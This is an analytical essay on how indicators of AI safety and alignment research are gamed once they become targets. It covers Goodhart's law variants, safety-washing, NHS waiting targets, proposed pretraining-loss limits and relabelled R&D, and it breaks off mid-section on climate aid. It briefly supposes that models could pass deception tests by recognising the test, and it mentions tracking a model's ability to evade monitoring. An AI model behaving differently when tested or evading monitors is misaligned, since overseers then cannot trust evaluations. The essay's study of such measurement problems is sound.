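# Goodhart effects and safety-washing when indicators of alignment research become public targets

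## Indicators of alignment research and what happens when they become targets

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend and remain correctable when they do not. It includes methods for training a model to follow instructions, tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and tests for deceptive behaviour. The broader term "safety research" also covers work against misuse, bias and unreliability, and most published numbers are for safety research as a whole.

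Few people with a stake in alignment research can judge it directly. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the models, and they publish only part of what they find. The rest appears in technical papers that a foundation officer or legislator cannot assess, and even specialists disagree about which lines of work will help. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or its treatment of animals, but that it is very hard to say objectively that a company is doing AI safety wrong, because nobody yet knows the correct approach.

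Outsiders therefore rely on indicators, which are published numbers or grades that stand in for something harder to observe, in this case the amount, quality or success of alignment research. An indicator becomes a target once the people or organizations it measures gain or lose money, reputation or legal standing because of it.

### Inputs, outputs and results

Input indicators measure the money, researchers and computing power that go into alignment research. Philanthropic funders look at yearly grant totals to judge whether the field is short of money, and the organisers of training programmes look at the number of full-time researchers. The usual indicator for computing power is the safety compute share, the fraction of a stated pool of compute that goes to safety work. Journalists and campaigners use it to hold companies to their promises, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute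 it had secured by then.

Output indicators measure what research produces. For example, a policy analyst can compare countries by the number of safety papers each publishes in a year, and a grant-maker can check how many people have downloaded a software tool for inspecting models.

Indicators of results measure whether the systems behave better. Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists MT-Bench among the common alignment evaluations. MT-Bench has 80 questions that run over several turns of conversation, and language models grade the answers by criteria designed to match human preferences. The other main kind of result is an incident rate, such as how often per thousand sessions a deployed model does something its operator had forbidden. Such a rate is clearly useful to regulators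 and insurers.

Inputs such as spending are the easiest indicators to count but the furthest from the goal, since a laboratory can spend a great deal and learn nothing. Results are closer to the goal but harder to interpret. A company that searches its logs more carefully will find more incidents, so its recorded incident rate can rise because its safety work has improved.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

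The best-known warning about targets comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, worked on the demand for money, meaning how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that this relationship looked statistically stable, both for a narrow measure of money and for a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this finding as one argument that it could drop its direct controls on lending in 1971 and rely on interest rates alone. Within a couple of years the relationship for broad money had broken down. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the removal of the controls, because banks newly free to compete bid up the interest on deposits until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed.

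The narrow measure, which the Bank had not adopted as its main gauge, remained reliable. In other countries, too, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch. Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. It stated that a statistical pattern somebody has noticed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

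The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view by studying social programmes, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with noticing the problem first, independently of Goodhart. Campbell wrote that "corruption pressures" on a social statistic grow as people rely on it more heavily to make decisions, and that it then becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much pupils gained on a test, and they taught the answers to items on that test.

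The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities. She drew on Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and called this Goodhart's law.

These sentences make different claims. Goodhart's is about a correlation that somebody tries to use for control. Nobody in his example had to cheat, and he leaves open whether anything of value suffers besides the correlation. Campbell adds that the pressure grows as the indicator is used more, and that the activity it measures deteriorates too. Suppose grants depend on a yearly count of safety papers. Goodhart's claim implies that the count will stop tracking progress. Campbell's also implies that researchers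 will drop slow projects that yield no papers, which leaves the field worse off than if nobody had counted.

Strathern's wording is easy to remember but, taken literally, too strong, because it leaves out both the matter of degree and Goodhart's "tend to". A measure that becomes a target can still carry information, though less than before. Campbell's point is that the size of the loss depends on the stakes attached to the measure, and this is the point a designer can do something about.

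### Four ways the link breaks

None of these sayings explains the mechanisms, of which there are several. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cares about a goal *G*, sees only a metric *M*, and accepts whatever scores at or above some threshold. The paper describes four variants of the effect.

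The regressional variant is a statistical effect that arises when the metric *M* equals the goal *G* plus noise. A foundation that ranks two hundred alignment proposals by reviewers' scores and funds the top ten will select partly for merit and partly for luck with the reviewers, so the funded projects will on average turn out worse than their scores suggest. If merit and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a proposal that scores ten points above average is expected to be only five points better than average. Selection still helps, because the funded proposals are better on average than the rejected ones. But Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the effect "cannot be avoided", because every inexact metric has some noise. The expected gap between score and merit also widens as the foundation becomes more selective.

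In the extremal variant, selection pushes the metric into a range where nobody had checked its link to the goal. The assumed relationship may have been too simple. When a field has fifty researchers, doubling the headcount may nearly double the useful work, so a straight line fits the data. A funder who extends that line to five thousand researchers runs into limits, such as too few experienced supervisors, whose effect was too small to see before. The relationship itself may also change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A test for deceptive behaviour could fail in the same way. A clean score is evidence of honest behaviour when models are too weak to tell the test from ordinary use, but once they can tell the difference, it may reflect only that they recognised the test.

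Causal Goodhart effects come from the regulator's own intervention. Suppose a ministry finds that laboratories with many alignment papers also release better-behaved models, because strong safety teams produce both. If the ministry then pays for editors to turn existing internal notes into papers, the number of papers rises without any change in the safety teams. A subtler effect occurs when someone changes the shared cause. A developer who trains a much larger model raises its general ability, which may raise its scores on several safety tests at once. Differences in score among models of that size have other causes, so a good result on one test predicts a good result on another less reliably than before.

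The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a (possibly legendary) reward that British authorities in colonial India offered for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Relabelling also fits this variant, because a company that benefits from a high safety compute share can class existing product work as safety research without changing the work. Output inflation is another example, where a team under pressure to publish splits one study into three papers.

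In another version, the regulator offers no reward, but the agent knows what the regulator will select on. The regulator's metric is its own goal plus an irrelevant factor, *M*<sub>R</sub> = *G*<sub>R</sub> + *X*, and the agent selects on *M*<sub>A</sub> = *G*<sub>A</sub> · *X*. For example, *X* could be fluency in the language of safety, which sways a funder's reviewers. A laboratory whose real interest is in more capable models then submits the capability projects it can describe most fluently in safety terms. If *X* varies around zero, the laboratory's metric is uncorrelated with its goal across all possible projects. But the funder unintentionally selects for high *X*, so the two are positively correlated among the projects it picks, and its selection serves the laboratory's goal.

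The first three variants can occur without bad intent, and the regressional one can occur even if nobody reacts to the metric. The fourth requires a difference in goals, but not dishonesty. For example, a young researcher may pick quick projects because hiring committees count papers, without deceiving anyone.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier statement of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" does not feel like something the original law was about. The second objection seems historically right, because Goodhart's banks changed their behaviour, whereas a noisy score overstates the winners even when nobody knows the score exists. In practice, regressional error in an indicator calls for a statistical correction, which does nothing against the other three types.

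### Two senses of safety-washing

A Goodhart effect occurs when an indicator becomes a less reliable measure because people are targeting it. Safety-washing is presenting work or results as progress in safety when they did little for safety in particular.

In its first sense, "safetywashing" is about reputation. Scholl (2022) proposed the word, by analogy with greenwashing, in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. His main example was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in California. The preserve was cheap to maintain but was the subject of advertising worth many millions, though Scholl took these figures from a book hostile to Chevron and warned that they might mislead. He argued that as alignment attracts more money and attention, more people will have reason to portray their projects as more alignment-friendly than they are. He thought this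 had already begun, and pointed to a new company that was training models to operate every API (the interface through which one program calls another) in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but admitted that he knew only what the company's website said.

Scholl did not treat every case as fraud. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment a little, and some of the people who put them up surely mean it. It is safer to say that he popularised the term than that he coined it. One reader replied that it had been well known among people working on AI ethics in 2018, and Scholl answered in the comments to *Safetywashing* that he had searched before writing and had not found much.

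The second sense concerns measured results and comes from Ren and colleagues, who use "safety-washing" to mean passing off capability gains as safety gains. They studied how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general ability across models. They compare AI with ordinary computing, where people can readily tell a faster system from a more secure one. If speed and security were as entangled as ability and safety are in AI, a speed-up could pass for security research.

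Safety-washing in Scholl's sense can work without any number, through a mission statement or a well-chosen job title. In Ren and colleagues' sense, it usually works through an indicator, and every figure may be accurate and reproducible even though the explanation for the higher score is wrong. Ren and colleagues are inconsistent about whether anyone is to blame. They accuse someone when they describe developers' capability improvements as "misrepresented" as safety advances, but not when they describe techniques as "misconstrued" as safety research.

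### Error, drift and deception

Manheim treats designing a metric that fits the goal and preventing gaming as distinct but connected problems. Indicators of alignment research raise a third problem because the meaning of their labels changes. These problems have different remedies, so it matters which one applies.

Honest error is the mildest case, and better measurement corrects it. A database might count a project twice because two foundations paid for it, or a team might credit its new training method with a better safety score that came from using a larger model. The database's maintainers can publish their counting rules so that others can find the duplicates, and the team can test the method on two models of the same size.

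The meaning of "alignment research" can change without anyone making a mistake. The older arguments for it were about systems that would do exactly what people asked for and not what they wanted. Ren and colleagues describe the complaint that current practice has reduced human values to preferences, and preferences to what customers want from tasks such as code completion and summarising. A count of "alignment papers" that spans this change will grow even if work on the older problem does not increase. The remedy is a dated, written definition and a recount of earlier years whenever the definition changes. Without a written definition, people cannot agree on whether the meaning has changed. *Beware safety washing* gives the example of companies that talk about "safety" when they mean that a model is unbiased and not hateful, but a reader who replied to it disputed that example.

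A company is being deceptive when it knowingly reports ordinary product work as safety research. More precise definitions help less in this case, since the company can describe the work to fit them. It helps to give an outsider access to the records and to penalize false statements.

Random error, drift and deception are hard to tell apart from a published series alone, though the pattern gives some clues. Random error scatters in both directions. Drift tends to be slow and to appear also among people who gain nothing by it, such as academics outside the companies. Deception should start when the number becomes a target and be concentrated among those who profit. Even that pattern isn't proof, because researchers who depend on an employer can make sincere mistakes that all happen to favour the employer. A rise that fits the pattern is a reason to ask for the records before accusing anyone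 of lying.

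## Deciding whether to publish an indicator

Error, drift and deception are hard to tell apart in a published series, so anyone planning an indicator should first ask whether to publish it. A funder can instead compute the number only for its own decisions, or publish the underlying material, such as a list of safety papers, without a total or a ranking. Publishing the indicator gives outsiders something to compare with a developer's press releases. It also puts pressure on the people and companies being measured, and economists have worked out fairly precisely when such pressure backfires.

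### Rewarding one task among several

In the simplest economic models of incentive pay, a worker has one task and the employer sees a noisy measure of how well it went. Stronger rewards bring more effort, and the employer limits the rewards only because the noise makes the worker's pay risky. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the worker several tasks. Pay then also shifts the worker's attention from one task to another, which can do more harm than the extra effort does good.

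Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that workers mind only how much attention their job takes in total, not how it is divided among tasks, so a bigger reward for one task always draws some attention away from the others. They show that the best contract can then be a fixed wage, even where good, objective measures of performance exist. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity gets weaker the harder it is to measure the activities that compete with it for time.

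An accurate indicator is therefore not necessarily safe to publish. Even a flawless count of safety papers could do harm by drawing researchers away from work that nobody counts, such as checking one another's results and training newcomers. This argument assumes that people will do some of the work without the reward, which is plausible for researchers who entered the field because AI worries them, but less so for a company that does safety work only because its customers expect it.

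Besides weakening rewards, an employer can change how tasks are divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one person should do the tasks that are easy to measure, under strong incentives, and another should do the rest. An employer can also restrict activities that compete with the hard-to-measure task. For example, a foundation could attach no reward to papers and instead require a company to keep its grant-funded safety staff off product work.

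### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers and is much simpler than Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A developer chooses an amount of real safety work, *r*, and an amount of gaming, *g*. Both draw on the same staff and compute, and together they cost (*r* + *g*)²/2. The public indicator equals *r* + 1.5*g*, so a unit of gaming raises it by half as much again as a unit of real work. The developer earns *b*, in money or reputation, for each point of the indicator. It also values each unit of real work at 1 for its own sake. Its payoff is therefore

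*b*(*r* + 1.5*g*) + *r* − (*r* + *g*)²/2.

Each additional unit of real work brings the developer *b* + 1, and each additional unit of gaming brings it 1.5*b*. Since both add the same amount to the cost, the developer puts all its effort into whichever brings in more. When *b* is below 2, it does *b* + 1 units of real work and no gaming. When *b* is above 2, it does 1.5*b* units of gaming and no real work.

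| Reward per point (*b*) | Real work, shared staff | Indicator, shared staff | Real work, separate staff | Indicator, separate staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 7.8 |

With shared staff, a moderate reward nearly triples real work compared with no reward. A slightly larger reward eliminates that work but raises the indicator from 2.9 to 4.7. Anyone who watches only the indicator will conclude that the larger reward worked very well.

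The tipping point depends on how many points a unit of gaming adds (*m*, with *m* above 1) and how much the developer values real work (*v*), both of which a designer can estimate. The developer switches to gaming once the reward per point, *b*, exceeds *v*/(*m* − 1). Doubling the yield of gaming from *m* = 1.5 to *m* = 3 lowers the tipping point from 2*v* to 0.5*v*. If gaming yields no more than real work, the developer never switches. But the publisher does not control *b*. A research group may publish a count as a curiosity, and a ministry may make it a condition of funding two years later.

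The last two columns of the table show what happens when gaming and real work do not compete, for example because a communications team does the gaming and researchers do the research. The cost is then *r*²/2 + *g*²/2. Real work equals *b* + 1 at every reward, so it never collapses. But the indicator becomes a worse guide to real work, because gaming begins as soon as there is any reward. At *b* = 1.9, the indicator is 7.2 for 2.9 units of real work.

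Most cases lie in between. Adding a term *krg* to the separate-staff cost covers them, with *k* = 0 for no competition and *k* = 1 for complete competition. At *k* = 0.8, real work peaks at about 2.1 when *b* is a little over 1, then declines gradually to zero at *b* = 5. The sudden collapse therefore comes from assuming complete competition, but real work still declines whenever *k* is above two-thirds.

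Whether to publish an indicator depends partly on how people are likely to game it. A manager can relabel a product team as a safety team in an afternoon, with little effect on anyone's research. Tuning a model to a particular safety benchmark disrupts research more, because it uses researchers' time and compute that could have gone into finding out whether the model is safe.

### Targets in English hospitals

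The best-studied test of strong public targets comes from health care. Patients in England's National Health Service (NHS) had long faced waits for routine operations. Around 2000, the government set maximum waits, published each hospital's figures and threatened to dismiss managers who missed the targets. From 2001, it also gave every NHS organisation a yearly star rating that combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score. Scotland had a similar tax-funded service but no such regime.

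In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared the change in English waiting times with the change in Scottish ones over the same period, to cancel out anything that affected both countries equally. English waits fell relative to Scottish ones. The Office of Health Economics (2016) puts the improvement in the share of patients who waited more than six months at about six or seven percentage points.

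A hospital could cut long waits by treating long-waiting patients at the expense of those who joined the list recently. That does not seem to have happened, since the University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?*, a project summary, reports that shorter waits fell too. According to OHE, a follow-up paper also found no loss of quality, as measured by death rates and readmissions.

The method assumes that, without the targets, waits in the two countries would have moved in parallel. England's six-month figure started worse and converged on Scotland's, so part of the gain may be catching up that would have happened anyway. Catching up cannot explain the change in the longest waits, where England overtook its neighbours. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that by the end of March 2003 virtually no English patient was officially waiting more than 12 months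 for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Bevan and Hood nonetheless wrote their paper as a warning, and their ambulance figures show why. From 1996 ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. The target had little effect until the government made it count heavily towards the star ratings. By the end of 2002–03 even the worst service reported nearly 70%. But inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. In an accurate record, the number of calls tails off unevenly as response times get longer. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had moved calls from just above the limit to just below it. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, and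 the share of emergency calls they classed that way ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the limit, and some doctors reported that their hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while performance was being measured. Officially, 96% of patients were dealt with in time in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been. In the worst case Bevan and Hood describe, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

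This last case also weakens the reassuring finding on quality. Death rates and readmissions would not register a patient who went blind because the hospital postponed a check-up. Bevan and Hood regard both measures as rough signs of quality at best, and they conclude that nobody knows how far gaming offset the reported improvements. From the centre, they argue, four situations look identical once a target has been met:

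- Performance is good everywhere.
- The measured services have improved at the expense of the unmeasured ones.
- Managers have met the letter of the target and defeated its purpose.
- The figures are false.

Still, false figures probably do not account for most of the fall in hospital waits. Auditors who spot-checked 41 NHS organisations in 2002 found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19, but deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three. The share of emergency department patients who reported waits within four hours also rose, from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% two years later, though a different body ran the later survey. The most reasonable reading is that the targets shortened waits, that official figures exaggerated the gain, and that some patients outside the targets were worse off as a result.

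It is unclear how far this supports targets for alignment research. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, suggest that targets may work where there is considerable consensus that performance needs to improve. English patients and politicians agreed that waits were too long, and patients value a shorter wait in itself. Safety papers are valuable only if they help make AI safer, and specialists disagree about which ones do.

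Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between indicators that are "dials", which give a reading one can act on, and "tin openers", which only prompt an inquiry. Waiting time came close to being a dial, and hospitals still gamed it. Most indicators of alignment research are tin openers. Publishing them to prompt questions makes sense, but the hospital evidence gives little support for tying money or dismissal to them.

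### Pretraining loss as a basis for limits

In late 2026 two AI companies argued in public over the drawbacks of pretraining loss as a measure, before anyone had set binding limits on it. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how poorly it predicts text held back from training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (perplexity is the same quantity on another scale). They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

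Loss measures a model's capability, not its safety, and the proposal uses it only to decide when developers must show better safety work. A developer that wants to escape the limit has to make its model look less capable than it is, whereas gaming an indicator usually means making a model look better.

Pachocki's argument for loss is that ordinary benchmarks stop being informative within a few model generations, while loss has tracked general progress throughout. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further surprises at around 0.70. He also names four weaknesses:

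- Developers test on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare.
- Loss does not correspond to any task people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable value, and as models approach it, small gains in loss will conceal large gains in ability.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving as they wish. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures he used. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's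 internal index of capability. The later o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137. A limit that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher.

Kaplan's second objection, according to another Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a developer could game the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, escaping the limit while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model trained never to produce the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test text. Auditors would easily notice that trick. They would have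 more trouble with a company that switched to another training objective or changed how it cuts text into units, since it might have honest reasons for either.

The remaining objection is another case of the multitask problem. A limit that covers only pretraining will leave out reinforcement learning and push companies to put more effort into it. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic said flawed reinforcement learning environments helped cause some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

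Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and add another, that companies would keep discovering better training methods and could use them all at once if the limit lapsed. They still favour a limit, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They think an incomplete limit is better than none unless it crowds out better measures, and that a first standard could be amended as people found ways round it. Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against a limit on loss alone, though Anthropic computed the capability scores itself. The figures are a weaker argument against Pachocki's proposal, because it also mentioned other measurements, though it did not specify them.

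The exchange also shows that publishing a number and attaching consequences to it are separate decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that publication would show competitors more clearly where it stood. Within weeks Kaplan responded "in kind" with Anthropic's own loss curve, so before any limit existed, outsiders had two series that companies rarely share.

They could also look for faults in the indicators. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for GPT-4o dividing text differently from GPT-4. Such an error is easy to fix while the number is only used in a chart. Once a limit depends on the number, any correction could move a company across that limit, which would give the company a reason to resist the correction.

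### Questions to ask before publishing

1. Who would decide something differently because of this number, and what would they rely on if it did not exist?
2. What is the cheapest way to raise it without doing better safety work, and how many points does that yield compared with the same effort spent honestly?
3. Would gaming take staff or compute away from research, or only distort the figure?
4. Which valuable work competes with what the number counts, and would anyone notice if that work stopped?
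5. Who might later attach money, rankings or legal duties to the number, and can the publisher discourage them or withdraw it?
6. Can someone outside the measured organisation check a sample of the records?
7. Would publishing it for a year or two with nothing at stake bring its faults to light first?

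## Defining safety research so that relabelled work does not count

Relabelling work is often the easiest way to raise an indicator of safety research, and academics can do it as readily as companies, by rewriting an abstract. Whether this works depends on the indicator's definition of safety research. The definitions now in use give very different totals even before anyone tries to game them.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

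The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of a research centre at Georgetown University, publishes data on trends in AI research. It defines safety research as work whose main aim is to make AI systems do their intended job in real-world use without causing much harm. This includes alignment with human intentions, monitoring of AI systems, robustness to noisy or hostile inputs, explainability, unwanted bias and user training. It excludes general gains in accuracy, most work on privacy, and the use of AI against problems in other fields, such as crime. ETO deliberately made the definition broad and warns that readers with narrower concerns may have different research in mind.

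The literature is too large to read in full, so ETO trained a classifier to find safety articles. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand from their titles and abstracts. Other researchers relabelled 256 of these and agreed with the original label 75% of the time; labelling by coin toss would give 50% agreement. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, most of which look for keywords, publication venues or dates. It combined the rules' results into "weak" labels, which are easy to produce but fallible, and used them to train a statistical model to recognise safety articles. In a test against the hand-made labels, 73% of the articles the model picked were about safety, and it found 80% of the safety articles in the sample. The sample drew partly on safety conferences and workshops, so a larger share of the model's picks may be wrong across AI research as a whole, where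 safety articles are much rarer.

Keyword rules select articles by their vocabulary. ETO's written definition excludes an otherwise unrelated article that adds a short impact assessment, but a model that learned from keywords can apply that exclusion only roughly. If a rule also treats recent articles as more likely to be about safety, some of the growth in the count comes from the rule. It is unclear how much influence such date-based rules have.

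With this classifier, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, still about 2% of the total. *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), from the news site Semafor, reported the earlier figure as evidence that there was more talk about safety than research on it. The article mentioned that ETO had chosen a broad definition, but not that a narrower one would have made the share even smaller.

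A tracker that appeared in 2026 uses such a definition. It covers papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorts each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class is for work on misalignment and the risks of frontier models. Explainability goes into a separate class with truthfulness and reliability, fairness goes into a class with ethics, and everything else counts as general capabilities. The language model also assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and uses a seven-point rubric to score how central safety is to the paper.

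| Conference year | Safety share | Papers classed as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. It overlaps heavily with explainability, which the tracker puts outside safety. A paper on why a model gave a certain answer could therefore be counted as safety or excluded, depending on whether its authors called it interpretability or explainability.

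ETO's figure of 2% for 2017–2022 is not comparable with the tracker's 8.3% for 2026, so the two don't show that safety's share has quadrupled. ETO's figure is a six-year average for English-language AI articles of every kind, including preprints, while the tracker's figures are yearly and cover only papers accepted by three selective conferences. For 2019 to 2022, which both sources cover, the tracker's share was 0.7%, about a third of ETO's. In the tracker's data alone, the share has grown 25-fold since 2019.

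Growth rates and rankings also depend on the definition. In ETO's latest data, the number of safety articles with American authors grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while the tracker's count for all countries rose from 9 to 370. ETO's ten most prolific companies include the engineering firm Robert Bosch, with 93 articles, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which have authors on 74 and 51 safety papers respectively in the tracker. Bosch is probably on the list for its work on reliable vehicles, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* also names it among the leading corporate publishers on autonomy.

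The sound way to connect the series is to run both classifiers on the same papers. ETO's *Documentation* for another of its products describes tags that the same safety classifier assigned to works in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Matching those tags to the conference papers would show how many papers count as safety research under both definitions and how many under only one.

### How existing work becomes safety research

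Suppose a team at an AI company works on making a model follow long instructions more accurately, because customers want that. One year, the team publishes a paper whose abstract describes the result as an improvement in "instruction following". The next year, the team extends the same method and describes the result as better "alignment with user intent". Since the tracker's classifier uses only the title and abstract, the new phrase may be enough to move the paper into the safety class. The new wording isn't dishonest, because doing what the user intends is part of most definitions of alignment.

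The company then renames the team from Model Quality to Model Behaviour and Safety, and its staff are now counted as safety researchers. Later it moves the project from the product division to the safety division. The project's computing budget moves too, which raises the company's safety compute share, another indicator with unclear boundaries. Each change makes the next easier to defend, because the team can cite its alignment papers to justify the new name and the company can cite the name to justify the transfer.

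Up to this point the research itself is the same. But a manager in the safety division might give the team different problems, and then the relabelling would have led to a real change.

Outsiders can look for relabelling by checking whether another category's count falls when the safety count rises. Relabelling moves existing work from one category to another, while new work paid for with new money raises the safety count without lowering any other. Economists have used this difference to measure relabelling in Chinese tax records.

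### Research spending at Chinese firms

China gives a large tax cut to firms that spend enough on research and development (R&D). Before 2008, firms that spent at least 5% of their sales on R&D could qualify for a tax rate of 15% instead of the standard 33%. A 2008 reform lowered the standard rate to 25% and set the R&D threshold at 6% of sales for small firms, 4% for medium-sized firms and 3% for large ones. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

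Many firms reported R&D at or just above the threshold for their size. Small firms clustered only at 6%, medium-sized ones only at 4% and large ones only at 3%, so the tax rule must have been the cause. Large foreign-owned firms had other tax breaks before the reform and did not cluster this way until they lost them.

Clustering alone does not reveal relabelling, because a firm just short of the threshold might really have spent more on research to reach it. But Chinese accounting rules class R&D as an administrative expense, alongside items such as office salaries and business travel, so a firm that relabels some of these other expenses as R&D will report less of them. Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses fell abruptly at each threshold. For large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. The researchers found no drop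 at the thresholds that applied to firms of other sizes, and no sign that firms had understated their sales to make R&D look proportionally larger.

To estimate how much reported R&D was relabelled, Chen and colleagues built a model in which firms choose between doing research and relabelling, and fitted it to the data for large firms. On average, relabelling made up 24.2% of the R&D that responding firms reported, ranging from about 4% at the tenth percentile to 42% at the ninetieth. The share was highest at firms with few good research opportunities. The policy also led the median responding firm to increase its true R&D by about 16%.

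Relabelling may not explain all of the drop in office costs. Some firms may have cut those costs to pay for research, or checked their accounts more carefully and found R&D they had previously missed. Chen and colleagues re-estimated their results assuming that such explanations accounted for a quarter of the drop, and their other results barely changed, but they did not test what happens if these explanations accounted for most of it.

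In their simulations, a bigger tax cut led to more real research but also to a larger relabelled share. They also compared the threshold with an ordinary tax credit, which pays firms for each additional unit of R&D. The credit is far cheaper for the government if nobody relabels, but the threshold is cheaper if firms relabel 24% under either policy. The authors argue that relabelling is easier under a credit because the tax authority has to spread its auditors across every firm, whereas under the threshold it can concentrate on those that apply for special status. Similarly, someone who counts safety projects could require developers to apply to have a project included and check those applications closely, instead of accepting every project that carries the label.

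The method of looking at what happens to the neighbouring category carries over to AI safety, but the 24% figure should not be applied there. Chinese firms faced audits and penalties, whereas nobody audits the use of the word "alignment" in an abstract.

### Foreign aid with a climate label

Climate aid is a closer parallel, because the label describes the purpose of the work and is applied by those who benefit from it. Donor governments mark each aid project according to whether climate is its "principal" objective, a "significant" one or neither. The marker for adapting to climate change dates from 2009, according to the OECD (2025), which collects the data. That same year, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion in climate finance by 2020, which turned the marked total into a target.

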